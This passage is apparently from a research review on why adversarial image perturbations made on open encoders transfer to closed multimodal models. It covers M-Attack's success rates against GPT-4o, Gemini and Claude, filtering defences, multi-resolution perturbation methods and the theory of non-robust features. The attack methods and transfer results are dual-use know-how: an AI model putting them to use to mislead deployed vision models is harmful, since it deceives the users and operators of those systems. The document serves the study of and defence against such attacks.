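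Menn and colleagues give two examples of targeted attacks, which resemble the attacks on closed models much more closely than untargeted ones do. When they altered a Siamese cat towards "tiger", its fur turned orange and its stripes became more pronounced. When they altered a hen towards "cock", its crest became larger and redder. They chose similar pairs because the features that different networks add can cancel in the average when the pair is dissimilar. There are many ways to turn a car into a snake, for example, so each network may add different features.

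This makes it harder to apply their account to closed models. M-Attack regularly turns one subject into an unrelated one, and according to Menn and colleagues, networks disagree most about what to add in such cases. An attacker who optimises one perturbation on several surrogates at once can avoid some of that disagreement by finding a solution that works for all of them. That solution may contain a recognisable target, but the experiment with averages doesn't establish that it does.

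### How well viewers detect the changes

In both of their studies with human viewers, Zhao and colleagues used the actual perturbations from attacks on closed models. In the study described earlier, viewers flagged 42% of the images altered at a budget of 16, and Zhao and colleagues emphasise the 58% that went unflagged. That emphasis makes the changes sound harder to notice than they are, because viewers flagged only 2% of the clean images and so were evidently very reluctant to call an image altered unless they were sure.

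Signal detection theory separates this reluctance from the ability to tell the images apart. Its measure of that ability is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of altered images that viewers flag and $F$ is the share of clean images that they flag by mistake. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on a normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A viewer who can't tell the images apart flags both kinds equally often and has a $d'$ of 0. Zhao and colleagues don't calculate it, but their figures give

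$$d'_{16} = z(0.42) - z(0.02) \approx -0.20 + 2.05 = 1.85$$

$$d'_{8} = z(0.274) - z(0.069) \approx -0.60 + 1.48 = 0.88$$

for budgets of 16 and 8. A viewer with a $d'$ of 1.85 who was equally willing to give either answer would label about 82% of the images correctly. Only about 18% of the altered images would then pass, instead of 58%. With a $d'$ of 0.88, the viewer would be right about 67% of the time. Halving the budget makes the changes much harder to detect, but not undetectable.

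These values are approximate, especially at a budget of 16, where the false alarm rate is close to zero. If the true rate were 4% instead of 2%, $d'$ would be about 1.55. The calculation also pools viewers who may not have been equally cautious. Most chatbot users aren't looking for altered images, so they would presumably notice fewer of them.

In the other study, Zhao and colleagues showed ten participants 40 altered images each, ten from each of four attacks. They told participants that exactly half were altered and asked them to select the 20 that looked most altered. Participants selected 84% of AnyAttack's images, 54% of SSA-CWA's, 30% of M-Attack's and 32% of M-Attack-V2's.

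These percentages rank the attacks by how noticeable they are, but they aren't detection rates. Participants had to select half of the images, so the four scores would average 50% however obvious the attacks were. The study shows that M-Attack's changes are less noticeable than AnyAttack's, but it doesn't show that people would miss 70% of M-Attack's changes.

The ranking also suggests that how noticeable a perturbation is depends on more than the size of its changes. SSA-CWA changes pixel values slightly more than AnyAttack on average, but participants selected its images much less often. AnyAttack's template-like patterns may be easier to notice. They are also less effective than M-Attack's perturbations on most closed models, so a pattern that stands out to people doesn't necessarily influence a model more.

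Neither study had participants report what they saw, so a $d'$ of 1.85 doesn't show whether viewers recognised the target in all, some or none of the images they flagged.

### Whether people's judgments shift towards the target

Researchers have asked people about the content of altered images, but those images were made to attack ordinary image classifiers rather than multimodal models. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), people saw images very briefly and had to choose between two wrong labels. They chose the attack's target label more than half the time. This bias was statistically significant when they answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

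Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit. They showed people two altered versions of the same photo and asked which looked more like, for example, a cat. In one experiment, they altered one version towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials they asked which version was more cat-like, and in others which was more truck-like. This rules out the possibility that people just picked the more distorted image, because the right answer depended on the question.

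People picked the predicted image more often than chance, by five to seven percentage points on average across perturbation budgets from 2 to 16. Even at a budget of 2, they picked it 52% of the time, while a neural network that Veerabadran and colleagues hadn't used to compute the perturbations picked it 85.3% of the time.

The perturbations therefore contain something that people also associate with cats, as the humanlike explanation requires. But the gap between 52% and 85% is large, and inattentive participants would account for only a little of it. The rest could arise because networks respond far more strongly than people do to the same faint shapes, or because most of the effect on networks comes from patterns that people don't respond to at all.

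If the humanlike explanation is right, perturbations with a more recognisable target should transfer better. Veerabadran and colleagues found that the strength of an image's effect on people only weakly predicted the strength of its effect on the unfamiliar network, with rank correlations of 0.13 to 0.29. The true correlations may be higher, because estimates of the effect on people were noisy for individual images.

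Another experiment compared a perturbation with its mirror image, each added to the same photo. If the perturbation had contained a free-standing faint cat, the mirrored version should have looked just as cat-like. But people preferred the original, again by five to seven points. The perturbation's influence must therefore have depended partly on how it lined up with the photo. It might, for instance, have strengthened an edge that could pass for an ear.

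This fits the finding that M-Attack's perturbations almost always fail when an attacker adds them to a different photo. Veerabadran and colleagues found that people judged perturbations from vision transformers to be more target-like than those from convolutional networks. They also found that the transformers' perturbations contained more edges, which tended to follow edges in the original photo. All of M-Attack's surrogates are vision transformers, so its perturbations might influence people more than those from older attacks on convolutional networks.

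People made few mistakes when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to classify a single altered image, even at a budget of 16. This supports the assumption that people still name the turtle, but the assumption may not hold for all kinds of images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that people often misclassified altered images from CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures 32 pixels wide. One participant described the attack as changing what the image showed or blurring part of the object into the background. Blurring would make an object harder to recognise without adding anything from a target, so such mistakes alone aren't evidence that people saw the class the network predicted.

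### What survives compression and purification

Filtering an altered image before the closed model receives it can show what kind of pattern the attack needs. Zhao and colleagues tried two filters. JPEG compression breaks an image into small blocks, describes each as a mixture of coarse and fine variations, and stores the fine ones less precisely. Diffusion-based purification adds random noise to the image and then has an image generator remove it, which replaces faint patterns with whatever the generator considers likely in a photo. The success rates of M-Attack-V2 were:

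| Closed model | No filter | JPEG | Mild purification | Strong purification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 97% | 72% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 97% | 82% | 56% | 8% |
| Claude 3.7 | 67% | 68% | 20% | 6% |

JPEG compression barely affects the attack on GPT-4o or Claude, so on those models the perturbations can't depend mainly on the finest pixel patterns. This rules out one popular idea of what a non-robust feature looks like, but not all non-robust features, because a faint ripple that repeats every 16 pixels survives compression as well as a faint wheel 60 pixels wide does, even though people wouldn't associate the ripple with a cannon.

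Purification doesn't distinguish the two explanations either, because both predict the fall from 99% to 7% on GPT-4o. The added noise hides faint shapes and faint textures alike, while the turtle, at full contrast, stays clear enough for the generator to restore. At the strong setting, the generator nearly redraws the picture, which should remove almost any perturbation.

The differences between models are a little more informative. JPEG compression lowered the attack's success rate on Gemini by 15 points but not on Claude, which fits the earlier evidence that Gemini responds to finer patterns than Claude. GPT-4o doesn't fit, because it also seemed to respond to fine patterns, yet JPEG hardly affected the attack on it. Mild purification hurt the attack most on Claude, perhaps only because the attack was weaker on Claude to begin with.

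Filtering the perturbation alone, before adding it to the photo, would be more useful. Researchers could blur it by increasing amounts, ask people at each stage whether they still recognise the target in the magnified version, and test the same stages on a closed model. If the attack kept working until people could no longer recognise the target, that would support the humanlike explanation. If its success rate fell sharply while the target was still obvious, the attack would have to depend mostly on finer patterns.

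### Tests that would isolate the visible part

Neither M-Attack paper reports a test that separates the readable part of a perturbation from the rest, although other researchers may have run one. Three such tests would require little more than the existing attacks.

One test would be to show people magnified perturbations in random order, without the target or a list of options, and have them write down what they recognise. Researchers could then check whether the perturbations that people could name misled closed models more often. To keep visually simple targets from skewing the result, they could pair each target with many source photos and compare successes and failures for the same target. The current GPT-6 models would suit this test well because M-Attack-V2 fails on them often enough to provide a comparison group of failed attacks.

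**Blending in the target.** The faint copy of the target suggested earlier as a control for universal perturbations could also stand in for M-Attack's perturbations. To stay within a budget of 16 everywhere, a simple blend of the source and target photos can contain at most 16/255, or about 6%, of the target. If the pixel values of both photos were spread evenly over the whole range and unrelated to each other, the average change would be

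$$\frac{16}{255} \times 85 \approx 5.3$$

steps, because two such values differ by 85 on average. That is only about half the average change in M-Attack-V2, so a fair comparison would use a stronger blend and cut off any change above 16.

If the blend misled closed models as often as M-Attack does, a faint picture of the target would be enough without optimisation. But the blend would contain the target's fine textures as well as its shapes, so researchers would need to repeat the test with a line drawing to see whether the shapes alone are enough. A failed blend would be harder to interpret, because an optimised perturbation might work better either by exaggerating the barrel and wheels, like a caricature, or by containing patterns that people don't use to recognise objects.

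Researchers could test the visible part by having one group of people outline everything they recognise in the magnified perturbation, then erasing those areas. As a control, they would erase areas of the same size in which nobody had recognised anything. Like the test by Menn and colleagues, this would remove any patterns in the outlined areas that people can't see. Cutting those areas into small tiles and shuffling them would be more precise, because it destroys a recognisable shape such as a wheel but keeps most of the texture inside each tile.

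M-Attack's perturbations depend on alignment with the source photo, so a shuffled one could fail only because it no longer lines up. The universal perturbations of Lu and colleagues would suit a shuffling test better, since they already work on many different photos and so depend less on exact alignment with any one.

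## Experiments on what makes a perturbation look like a picture

In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan changed the constraints of an attack on CLIP one at a time while keeping the target the same, which directly tests the constraint-based explanation. They constructed the perturbations with a method from their work on defences.

### A perturbation made of 224 layers

Most attacks adjust the pixel values of the perturbation directly. Fort and Lakshminarayanan instead write the perturbation $\delta$ as a sum of layers:

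$$\delta = \sum_{r=1}^{224} \mathrm{rescale}_{224}(\delta_r)$$

Layer $\delta_r$ is $r$ by $r$ pixels, and "rescale" enlarges it smoothly to the full 224 by 224 pixels. The first layer is a single colour across the whole image, the second has four colours that blend into each other, and the last has a separate value for every pixel. The attacker optimises all the layers together.

The coarse layers change which perturbation the optimisation finds, but they don't make any new perturbations possible, because the last layer can already represent every image of this size. Together, the layers contain about 11.3 million values, 75 times as many as the image. A small example (not from the paper) shows how the coarse layers change the result.

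Suppose there are just two layers, one with a value for every pixel and one with a value for every block of two by two pixels. If brightening any of the four pixels in a block would raise the similarity to the target by the same amount, the gradient for the block's value is four times as large as the gradient for each pixel's value, because the block's value affects all four pixels. A plain gradient step then brightens each pixel by five units, one from its own value and four from the block's. If the similarity would instead rise when two of the pixels became brighter and the other two darker, the four effects on the block's value cancel out, and each pixel changes by only one unit.

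Smooth patterns therefore grow faster than fine ones, and coarser layers widen this gap. In the 1×1 layer, each colour value receives the summed gradient of all 50,176 pixels. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that the values in their finished $r \times r$ layers are roughly proportional to $1/r$, so the 2×2 layer has about 64 times the contrast of the 128×128 layer.

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) is a guide to creating images that strongly activate parts of a network. It describes the general principle that rewriting an image in terms of different variables doesn't change which solutions are best, but can change which one the optimisation finds.

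### One caption, four perturbations

Fort and Lakshminarayanan optimised four perturbations on CLIP for the same caption, "a beautiful photo of the University of Cambridge, detailed", and added one constraint at a time:

1. With only the full-resolution layer, as in a standard attack, the result looked like pure noise.
2. They then added random noise to the pixels during the optimisation. A hint of structure appeared, but the result still looked mostly like noise.
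3. When they also shifted the image randomly, the shapes of Cambridge buildings became recognisable.
4. With all 224 layers as well, the result was a fully readable picture.

This is what the constraint-based explanation predicts. The caption never changed, so the constraints must have determined whether noise or a picture appeared.

The plain attack may have succeeded even though its result looks like noise. Fort and Lakshminarayanan don't report the final similarities, but in the AttackVLM experiments, unrelated photos altered to match a caption had higher encoder similarity to that caption than pictures generated from it.

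Noise may even be the normal result of an unconstrained search. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) presents samples from the set of images that CLIP accepts for captions such as "a photo of a bedroom". All of them look like noise, as do the samples for a meaningless string of letters. Readable pictures probably make up a tiny part of each set, so such a search is unlikely to end at one.

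The four steps build on each other, so they don't show what the layers would do alone. Fort and Whitaker later tried the opposite combination in *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025), using random changes and several encoders but no layers. This gave the image some structure but no coherent scene. They also report that the layers aren't sufficient without the random shifts and noise. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert trace both random shifts and the use of several scales to work from 2015.

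The third step is the closest to M-Attack, because random shifts, like the random crops in crop matching, favour patterns that work at many positions. The ranges are also similar. Fort and Whitaker shift the image by up to 56 pixels in each direction, and the position of M-Attack's smallest square crops varies by up to 66 pixels. Crops also vary the size at which the encoder receives the pattern, but M-Attack optimises a single full-resolution perturbation. Its perturbations should therefore contain recognisable shapes without being complete pictures, which fits the published examples.

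The demonstration covers only appearance. Fort and Lakshminarayanan didn't send the four versions to a closed model at the same perturbation budget, which would have shown whether transfer improves at the same steps as readability. The experiments with crops suggest that the third step would help transfer, since a perturbation that works only in one position transfers badly. The layers may matter much less for transfer than for appearance, since M-Attack almost always succeeded on GPT-4o without them.

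### Single examples of transfer

Fort and Lakshminarayanan did test the complete method on commercial products, and GPT-4 wasn't the only one to take the turtle for a cannon. The table gives the main content of the answers at four perturbation budgets:

| Product | 20 | 30 | 40 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | turtle | cannon | cannon | cannon |
| Bing Copilot | turtle | cannon | cannon | cannon |
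| Claude 3 | turtle | cannon under water | cannon | cannon |
| Gemini Advanced | turtle | turtle | turtle in a pool | turtle firing a cannon |

The second example was a photo of Stephen Hawking, altered to match an image from the music video for Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up". At a perturbation budget of 20, GPT-4 still named Hawking, but at 30 it named the song. Claude described a young blond man singing into a vintage-style microphone, and Bing described a seated person singing into a microphone. Gemini refused to answer, even about the original photo.

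The perturbation evidently contained the microphone and the singing as well as the general idea of a person, which is a striking level of detail. But these are two hand-picked cases with budgets well above the usual one. With a budget of 70, pixel values can change by more than a quarter of the full range, and people could presumably make out the cannon too. The later tests of M-Attack on hundreds of pairs are much better evidence of how often such attacks work.

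The mixed answers are more informative about how the attack works. Claude described the cannon as being under water, and at a budget of 70, Gemini described a turtle in a red jacket firing it. In both cases, the perturbation seems to have added the target to the scene without erasing the source. A faint picture of a cannon would probably have this effect, but a texture that the models associate with cannons could have it too.

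Fort and Lakshminarayanan also applied the method to ordinary image classifiers. They optimised images for the classifiers' labels, such as "geyser" and "lakeside", on seven classifiers at once. GPT-4 and Gemini correctly identified all eight of the images they were given. The perturbations didn't have to be small, so the result shows that the method can produce recognisable pictures, but not that a faint version of the same picture would mislead a model.

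### The Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis

A perturbation that looks like its target suggests that the attacked model has learned something humanlike. Fort and Lakshminarayanan go further. Their Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis is that if attacks on a model typically produce changes that make sense to people, the model will also be robust, meaning that small perturbations will rarely mislead it. If that were true, researchers could judge how humanlike a model's vision is by how its perturbations look.

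They supported the hypothesis with a defence for image classifiers. Their classifier receives each image at four resolutions at once, with random noise and small random shifts, and makes a separate prediction from each of many intermediate stages of the network. A voting rule called CrossMax combines these predictions by using, for example, the third-highest score for each class, so that one stage with a badly wrong score can't decide the outcome.

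Attacks on this classifier produced changes that people could understand. One attack divided a pear into two apples by adding an edge, and another turned parts of a bicycle's frame into the body of a snake. Starting from plain grey, the method produced recognisable pictures for all 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a collection of images 32 pixels wide.

The pictures also transferred. An ordinary classifier and a third one, which other researchers had trained to resist attacks, both labelled an apple generated on the defended classifier as an apple. Images generated on either of those two received the intended label only from the classifier they came from. This is one of the few direct comparisons between readable and less readable images, and the readable ones transferred better. But the paper shows only two classes, apple and girl, and the images came from different classifiers, so something other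 than readability could explain the difference.

The robustness results held up much less well. Zhang, Schlarmann, Nikolić, Carlini, Croce, Hein and Tramèr retested the defence with stronger attacks in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024). At a budget of 8, the defence had originally scored 48% on CIFAR-100 and 62% on CIFAR-10, but under the new attacks its accuracy was only 14% and 11%. The defended classifier's gradients still looked humanlike, but it had seemed robust mostly because the earlier attacks were weak.

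#### Gradient masking

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues attribute the earlier results to gradient masking. A defence can make the attacker's gradient misleading or very noisy without removing the perturbations that would fool the model. A standard attack then fails to find them, so the model looks robust until someone uses a better search method.

Two parts of the defence have this effect. Because of the random noise and shifts, the attacker gets the gradient for a slightly different version of the image each time. When the voting rule counts only the third-highest score for a class, only the stage that supplied that score contributes to the gradient for that class. Once the attacker has changed the score, another stage may supply the third-highest one, and the previous step may have done nothing to fool that stage.

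Fort and Lakshminarayanan checked for signs of gradient masking by replacing the voting rule with a simple average. The classifier kept much of its measured robustness, which they took as reassuring. But this check left the random noise and shifts in place, and it relied on the same kind of standard attack that gradient masking defeats.

The first version of the retest reported even lower accuracies, 1% on CIFAR-100 and 4% on CIFAR-10. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced these to a bug. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds and was supposed to keep the image within 8 steps of the original. Each round instead kept it within 8 steps of the previous round's result, so the total change could reach 160 steps. In Fort's replication, it reached 15.8 steps after two rounds and 30.5 after four. Zhang and Tramèr acknowledged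 the mistake, and the figures of 14% and 11% come from their corrected version.

The original claim still doesn't hold after the correction. Fort's own attack stayed within the proper budget and targeted a stronger version of the classifier than the first retest did. In preliminary results, it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 to somewhat more than 20%, which is better than 14% but still far below 48%.

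#### Attacks that also mislead people

Fort argues that the remaining failures need a different interpretation, because some of the successful attacks also change what people see. In a lecture at EPFL, he showed the audience altered images of a house and the sea, along with a short list of classes. Most people took the house for a road and the sea for a mountain, as the classifier had. If an altered image looks like a road to people, it seems wrong to count "road" as a mistake.

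This could explain some of the failures, but two examples can't show how many. Dujmović and colleagues found that people agree with a classifier much less often when the alternatives are also plausible, so the short list of classes matters too. The images were tiny and probably ambiguous to begin with, and Fort doesn't report how the audience labelled the unaltered versions.

#### What remains of the hypothesis

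The retest shows that the hypothesis doesn't work as a way to check robustness. The gradient shows only which small change raises the model's score fastest, and that change may well add an edge that turns a pear into two apples. But a robust model must also withstand every other small change, including noise-like ones that a simple attack doesn't find. Requiring even the strongest attacks to produce readable changes could save the hypothesis, but testing this would mean finding those attacks first, and they would already show whether the model is robust.

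Readable perturbations are still some evidence of robustness, though a model can have them without being very robust, and vice versa. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) summarises earlier research in which robust models tended to have gradients that look meaningful to people, and training a model to have such gradients could make it more robust. In the paper's own comparison, more robust models also showed more recognisable structure.

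The criticism applied only to the defence. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues don't dispute that multi-resolution perturbations can mislead models they were not computed on, and Tramèr, one of the critics, later worked with Fort on a study that relies on this. In attacks on closed models, a clear cannon in a perturbation doesn't show that the surrogate's vision is humanlike overall, because the same surrogate may respond just as strongly to patterns in which people see nothing.

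### Making pictures with an encoder

In Direct Ascent Synthesis, Fort and Whitaker dropped the source photo and the small budget to find out how much of a picture an encoder can supply. Their image $I$ is

$$I = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\tanh\left(\sum_{r=1}^{224} \mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r)\right)$$

where the layers $P_r$ have the same form as before. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so every pixel value ends up between 0, which is black, and 1, which is white. They then maximised the similarity between the image's embedding and a caption's, using three CLIP encoders and 32 randomly shifted, noisy versions of the image at each step.

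After 100 steps, which take seconds on one graphics processor, the result was a recognisable volcano, city or flag. Nobody had trained these encoders to produce images. Four separate runs for an erupting volcano in Iceland all produced a plume of smoke and a landscape, but with different lighting and details.

They also used the embedding of an existing picture as the target, which contains about 300 times fewer numbers than the picture. The reconstructions had the same main objects, colours and general layout as the original, but finer details varied between attempts. The attacker's layers start without any information about the picture, so the layout must come from the embedding. This helps explain how an attack that compares only embeddings can transfer something as specific as a child eating cake.

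Fort and Whitaker illustrate this with a diagram in which many different images share one embedding. Some are readable, others look like noise, and the layers steer the optimisation towards the readable ones. They note that their images have a spectrum typical of photographs, with power falling by a factor of about four each time spatial frequency doubles. But a spectrum, like the distribution of pixel values discussed earlier, doesn't determine how a picture is arranged, so this result is weak evidence that the images contain real objects.

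Fort and Whitaker also improved the look of the pictures by adding text targets that favour high-quality computer graphics and others that discourage overlapping exposures. They had to steer the optimisation away from written text too, because images optimised with CLIP otherwise tend to spell out the subject. People could easily read the word "cannon" in an image, but they don't use it to recognise a cannon, so a legible feature isn't necessarily humanlike in the sense that matters here.

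The evaluation consists mainly of examples, and their quality varies between runs and captions. Some CLIP encoders worked particularly badly for no obvious reason. This suggests that the constraints alone don't make the pictures, since the choice of encoder shouldn't matter so much if they did.

### Pictures from different layers of one model

In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) used Direct Ascent Synthesis to find where in a multimodal model words and pictures have similar representations. They studied Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. Its vision encoder processes an image and passes the results to a 34-layer language model, which also processes text.

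For a word such as "Jupiter", the researchers recorded the list of numbers that represents it at a particular layer and subtracted the average for 100 other words, to isolate what is specific to Jupiter. They then optimised an image, starting from grey, until its representation at that layer pointed in a similar direction to the result of that subtraction. Finally, they asked GPT-5, which was not used in the optimisation, to say in one word what the image showed.

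They tested more than 100 concepts in 13 categories. When the question named the category, as in "What animal is in the image?", GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals made from the first layer, about half of the activities and 70% of the seasons. The result for seasons is less impressive than it looks, since guessing among four answers would give 25%. The rate for animals is imprecise because the test included only ten, but guessing can't explain it, and GPT-5 recognised about 45% of them even without the hint. It did much worse on most other categories without the hint, and almost always failed to recognise famous people and nationalities even with it.

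The drop in recognition at the middle layers is the most useful evidence on whether the constraints make a perturbation look like a picture. With the category hint, GPT-5 recognised about 40% of the animals from layer 10, almost none from layers 15 and 20, and about a quarter from layer 25. Wybitul and colleagues used the same optimisation settings for all four layers, so the constraints can't have caused the difference. The constraints are evidently not enough to produce a recognisable animal when the layer's representation doesn't lead to one.

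A separate test suggests why. In Gemma's middle layers, the representations of the words "apple" and "orange" were more similar to those of white noise than to those of photos of either fruit. Maximising similarity in those layers could easily produce images that don't look like fruit. InternVL3 didn't have this problem, and GPT-5 still recognised animals in perturbations made using InternVL3's middle layers.

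Wybitul and colleagues also report that GPT-5 recognised many images that they thought people would find difficult, though they didn't test human viewers. This matters for the dispute about transfer. In an attack with a budget of 16, people might miss the cannon only because it is so faint. Low contrast is a less likely explanation here, because these images used the full range of pixel values. The images may contain shapes that are too fragmented for people to put together, or patterns that Gemma and GPT-5 both use but people don't. In either case, the constraints that favour readable pictures don't guarantee that a transferable image is readable.

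Some of the images contained written words instead of a picture of the concept, even at the first layer. Wybitul and colleagues didn't count them, so it is unclear how many of the recognised images depended on text. Text was common among the objects and cities that GPT-5 recognised without a hint.

### What the encoder contributes

The encoder's contribution is clearest when the constraints stay fixed and only the target changes. Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a painting of Isaac Newton and optimised it towards the names of Albert Einstein, Queen Elizabeth and Nikola Tesla. Each time, the face changed to resemble the person named. Nothing in the 224 layers distinguishes Einstein from Tesla, so that information must have come from CLIP.

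This rules out the strongest version of the constraint-based explanation, in which the optimisation method alone produces the target seen in a perturbation. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert warn that when researchers use a second network, trained on real images, to make the results look natural, it becomes hard to tell what comes from the network being studied and what comes from the constraint. Random shifts and coarse layers carry much less of this risk because they contain no pictures.

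An encoder can hold information about an object's shape without relying on it to recognise the object. In one example from *Feature Visualization*, an optimised image seemed to show that a unit in a network responded to the tops of dogs' heads, including the eyes. When the researchers optimised several images to differ from one another, some had no eyes, and the unit turned out to respond mainly to the texture of fur. It also responded to a photo of a spoon with a similar texture and colour. A recognisable barrel in a perturbation could be misleading in the same way if the encoder mostly responds to the metal surface that usually comes with it.

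*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that an image optimised to activate a unit can be completely misleading about what that unit responds to in photos. The researchers added a small circuit to a classifier to detect whether the input was a natural photo or an image being optimised. One unit then responded to feathers in photos, but optimising an image for that unit produced a doughnut. Manipulating all the units in the last layer this way only reduced the classifier's accuracy on photos from 69.1% to 68.7%.

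Geirhos and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in ordinary networks, though nobody suspects that CLIP contains such a circuit. If an optimised image of a cat shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate mostly the same units as photos of cats do. But they found that networks process the two kinds of image along largely different paths. A clear cannon in a perturbation is therefore weak evidence of how the encoder recognises cannons in photographs. It is better evidence about transfer, because the closed model receives the optimised pattern itself.

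Fort and Lakshminarayanan found a related difference inside a classifier under attack. They trained a simple readout for each layer of a network to predict the class from that layer's output. When a standard attack with a budget of 8 made the network mistake one object for another, only the readouts from the last few layers predicted the target class, while those from earlier layers still mostly predicted the original class. If the attack had turned a dog into a car by adding recognisable wheels, one would expect signs of the car to appear earlier, in the layers that respond to parts of objects.

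That attack used no layers or other constraints to make the perturbation readable. Applying the same readouts to the four Cambridge images, or to M-Attack's perturbations on an open CLIP encoder, would help show whether the visible shapes matter. If the target appeared in earlier encoder layers as the perturbation became more readable, the encoder would probably be responding to the shapes as parts of an object. If the target still appeared only at the end of the encoder, the shapes could be little more than a by-product.

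## Theories of why perturbations transfer

The argument that closed models share humanlike features with open encoders has two steps. The first is that the perturbations transfer, so the models must share features. The second is that the perturbations look like their targets, so the shared features must be ones that people use. The first step fails if models can give the same wrong answer without having anything relevant in common. The second fails if, for example, a perturbation contains a visible cannon but only other patterns in it mislead the models.

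Most of the theory concerns image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, and much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes. The results may not carry over to multimodal models. But researchers can change a classifier's training data and retrain it, which only the developer can do with a closed model.

### Training on relabelled images

The best-known evidence that models share features people don't use comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number. If a task has two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful but non-robust when

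$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0 \quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] < 0$$

The feature tends to indicate the right class on ordinary images, but the wrong class once an attacker adds the worst permitted perturbation $\delta$ to each image.

To find out whether such features exist in real photos, they ran this experiment:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
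2. They slightly altered every training photo so that the classifier gave it a particular wrong label. In one version, the wrong label followed a fixed rule, so that, for example, every bird became a "cat" and every cat a "deer".
3. They replaced the correct labels with these wrong ones.
4. They trained a new classifier on the relabelled photos and tested it on unaltered photos with their correct labels.

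To a person, everything labelled "cat" in this training set looks like a bird. A classifier that learned only from the visible content would call birds cats and get almost every test photo wrong. The new classifier got 43.7% right, compared with 10% for guessing. When Ilyas and colleagues chose the wrong labels at random, which made the visible content useless instead of misleading, accuracy rose to 63.3%. Training on the original photos gave 95.3%.

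The new classifier could only have learned what a cat is from the perturbations, so they must contain patterns that also occur in real photos of cats. Ilyas and colleagues argue that this explains transfer, because two networks that learn from similar photos will probably pick up many of the same patterns, and a perturbation that contains those patterns misleads both. When Ilyas and colleagues tested five network designs, the ones that learned best from the relabelled photos were also the ones the original perturbations misled most often.

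This supports the first step of the argument but undermines the second, because the models share features that have little to do with what people see. These features may still be real properties of photographs. The philosophical paper *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss them because human eyesight isn't sharp enough or because the features are spread across the whole image.

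A feature can be both non-robust and humanlike, though, because robustness depends on how easily a small change can reverse the feature, while humanlikeness depends on which pattern it responds to. For example, an encoder might respond strongly to extremely faint wheels. Such features could explain some attacks on closed models, but they fit the fixed-rule experiment badly. The clearly visible cats in that training set were all labeled "deer", so a classifier that had learned the shape of a cat should mostly have called cats deer.

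### How a faint pattern can outweigh a visible one

Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a simple mathematical model of two classes whose measurements vary around averages of $\mu$ and $-\mu$. If the measurements vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma$, the most accurate classifier weights each measurement in proportion to $\mu/\sigma^2$.

Suppose that a photo provides just two measurements (the numbers here are only an illustration). One describes how barrel-like the main shape is. It averages 10 for cannons and −10 for turtles, with a standard deviation of 10, because photos show cannons from many angles. The other describes a fine grain and averages 1 and −1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The weights are then

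$$\frac{10}{10^2} = 0.1 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{0.5^2} = 4$$

The classifier gives the grain 40 times as much weight per unit as the barrel measurement, because the grain is faint but reliable. An attacker has to change the grain by only 2 to move it from a typical turtle's value to a typical cannon's, but would have to change the barrel measurement by 20.

The classifier's weights are also its gradient, so the change that raises the "cannon" score fastest is almost entirely grain, even though cannons and turtles differ far more in whether they have a barrel. The change would look meaningless to a person.

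Training the classifier to withstand small perturbations has roughly the same effect as adding a fixed variance to every measurement. If the added variance is 25, the barrel's weight becomes 10/125, or 0.08, and the grain's becomes 1/25.25, or about 0.04. The barrel's weight is now twice the grain's, so the gradient looks more like a cannon. In this model, the same training makes the classifier more robust and its gradients more readable.

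### Perturbations that don't transfer

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, one of several replies to Ilyas and colleagues in the online journal Distill, Nakkiran (2019) constructed perturbations that contain no features other networks can use. At each step, the attack moved one CIFAR-10 classifier towards the target label while keeping ten similar classifiers at the correct label. This is the reverse of an ensemble attack such as M-Attack, which keeps what the surrogates have in common.

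With a budget of 8, a standard attack made a newly trained classifier give the target label 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran's perturbations did so 0.8% of the time, although they misled the classifier they were made for 98.6% of the time. A new classifier also learned almost nothing about the target classes from them. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-rule experiment with these perturbations, the new classifier got 2.5% of the test photos right, compared with 23.7% for one trained with the standard attack's perturbations.

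So a perturbation can succeed on one network without containing anything that other networks would recognise. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed otherwise, and that the result strengthens their explanation of transfer. Another network could learn from the perturbations that transferred, but could learn almost nothing from those that didn't. This is good support for the first step of the argument, at least for networks of the same design trained on the same photos.

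Nakkiran's results also show that the new classifier learned from the visible content of its training photos. After training on photos altered by the standard attack, it gave 40.4% of test photos the label that its training photos had paired with similar visible content. It gave only 23.7% the correct label, which it could have learned only from the perturbations. When the attack limited the total size of the change instead of the change to each pixel value, these figures were 27.3% and 33.2%. How much a network learns from each source depends on the kind of attack.

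Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested whether the perturbations also contain faint traces of robust features. Goh took ten features from a simple classifier that is provably robust to small perturbations, and trained another classifier on the relabelled photos using only those features. It got 23.5% of the test photos right when the labels were random, well above the 10% expected from guessing, and 6.8% when the labels followed the fixed rule.

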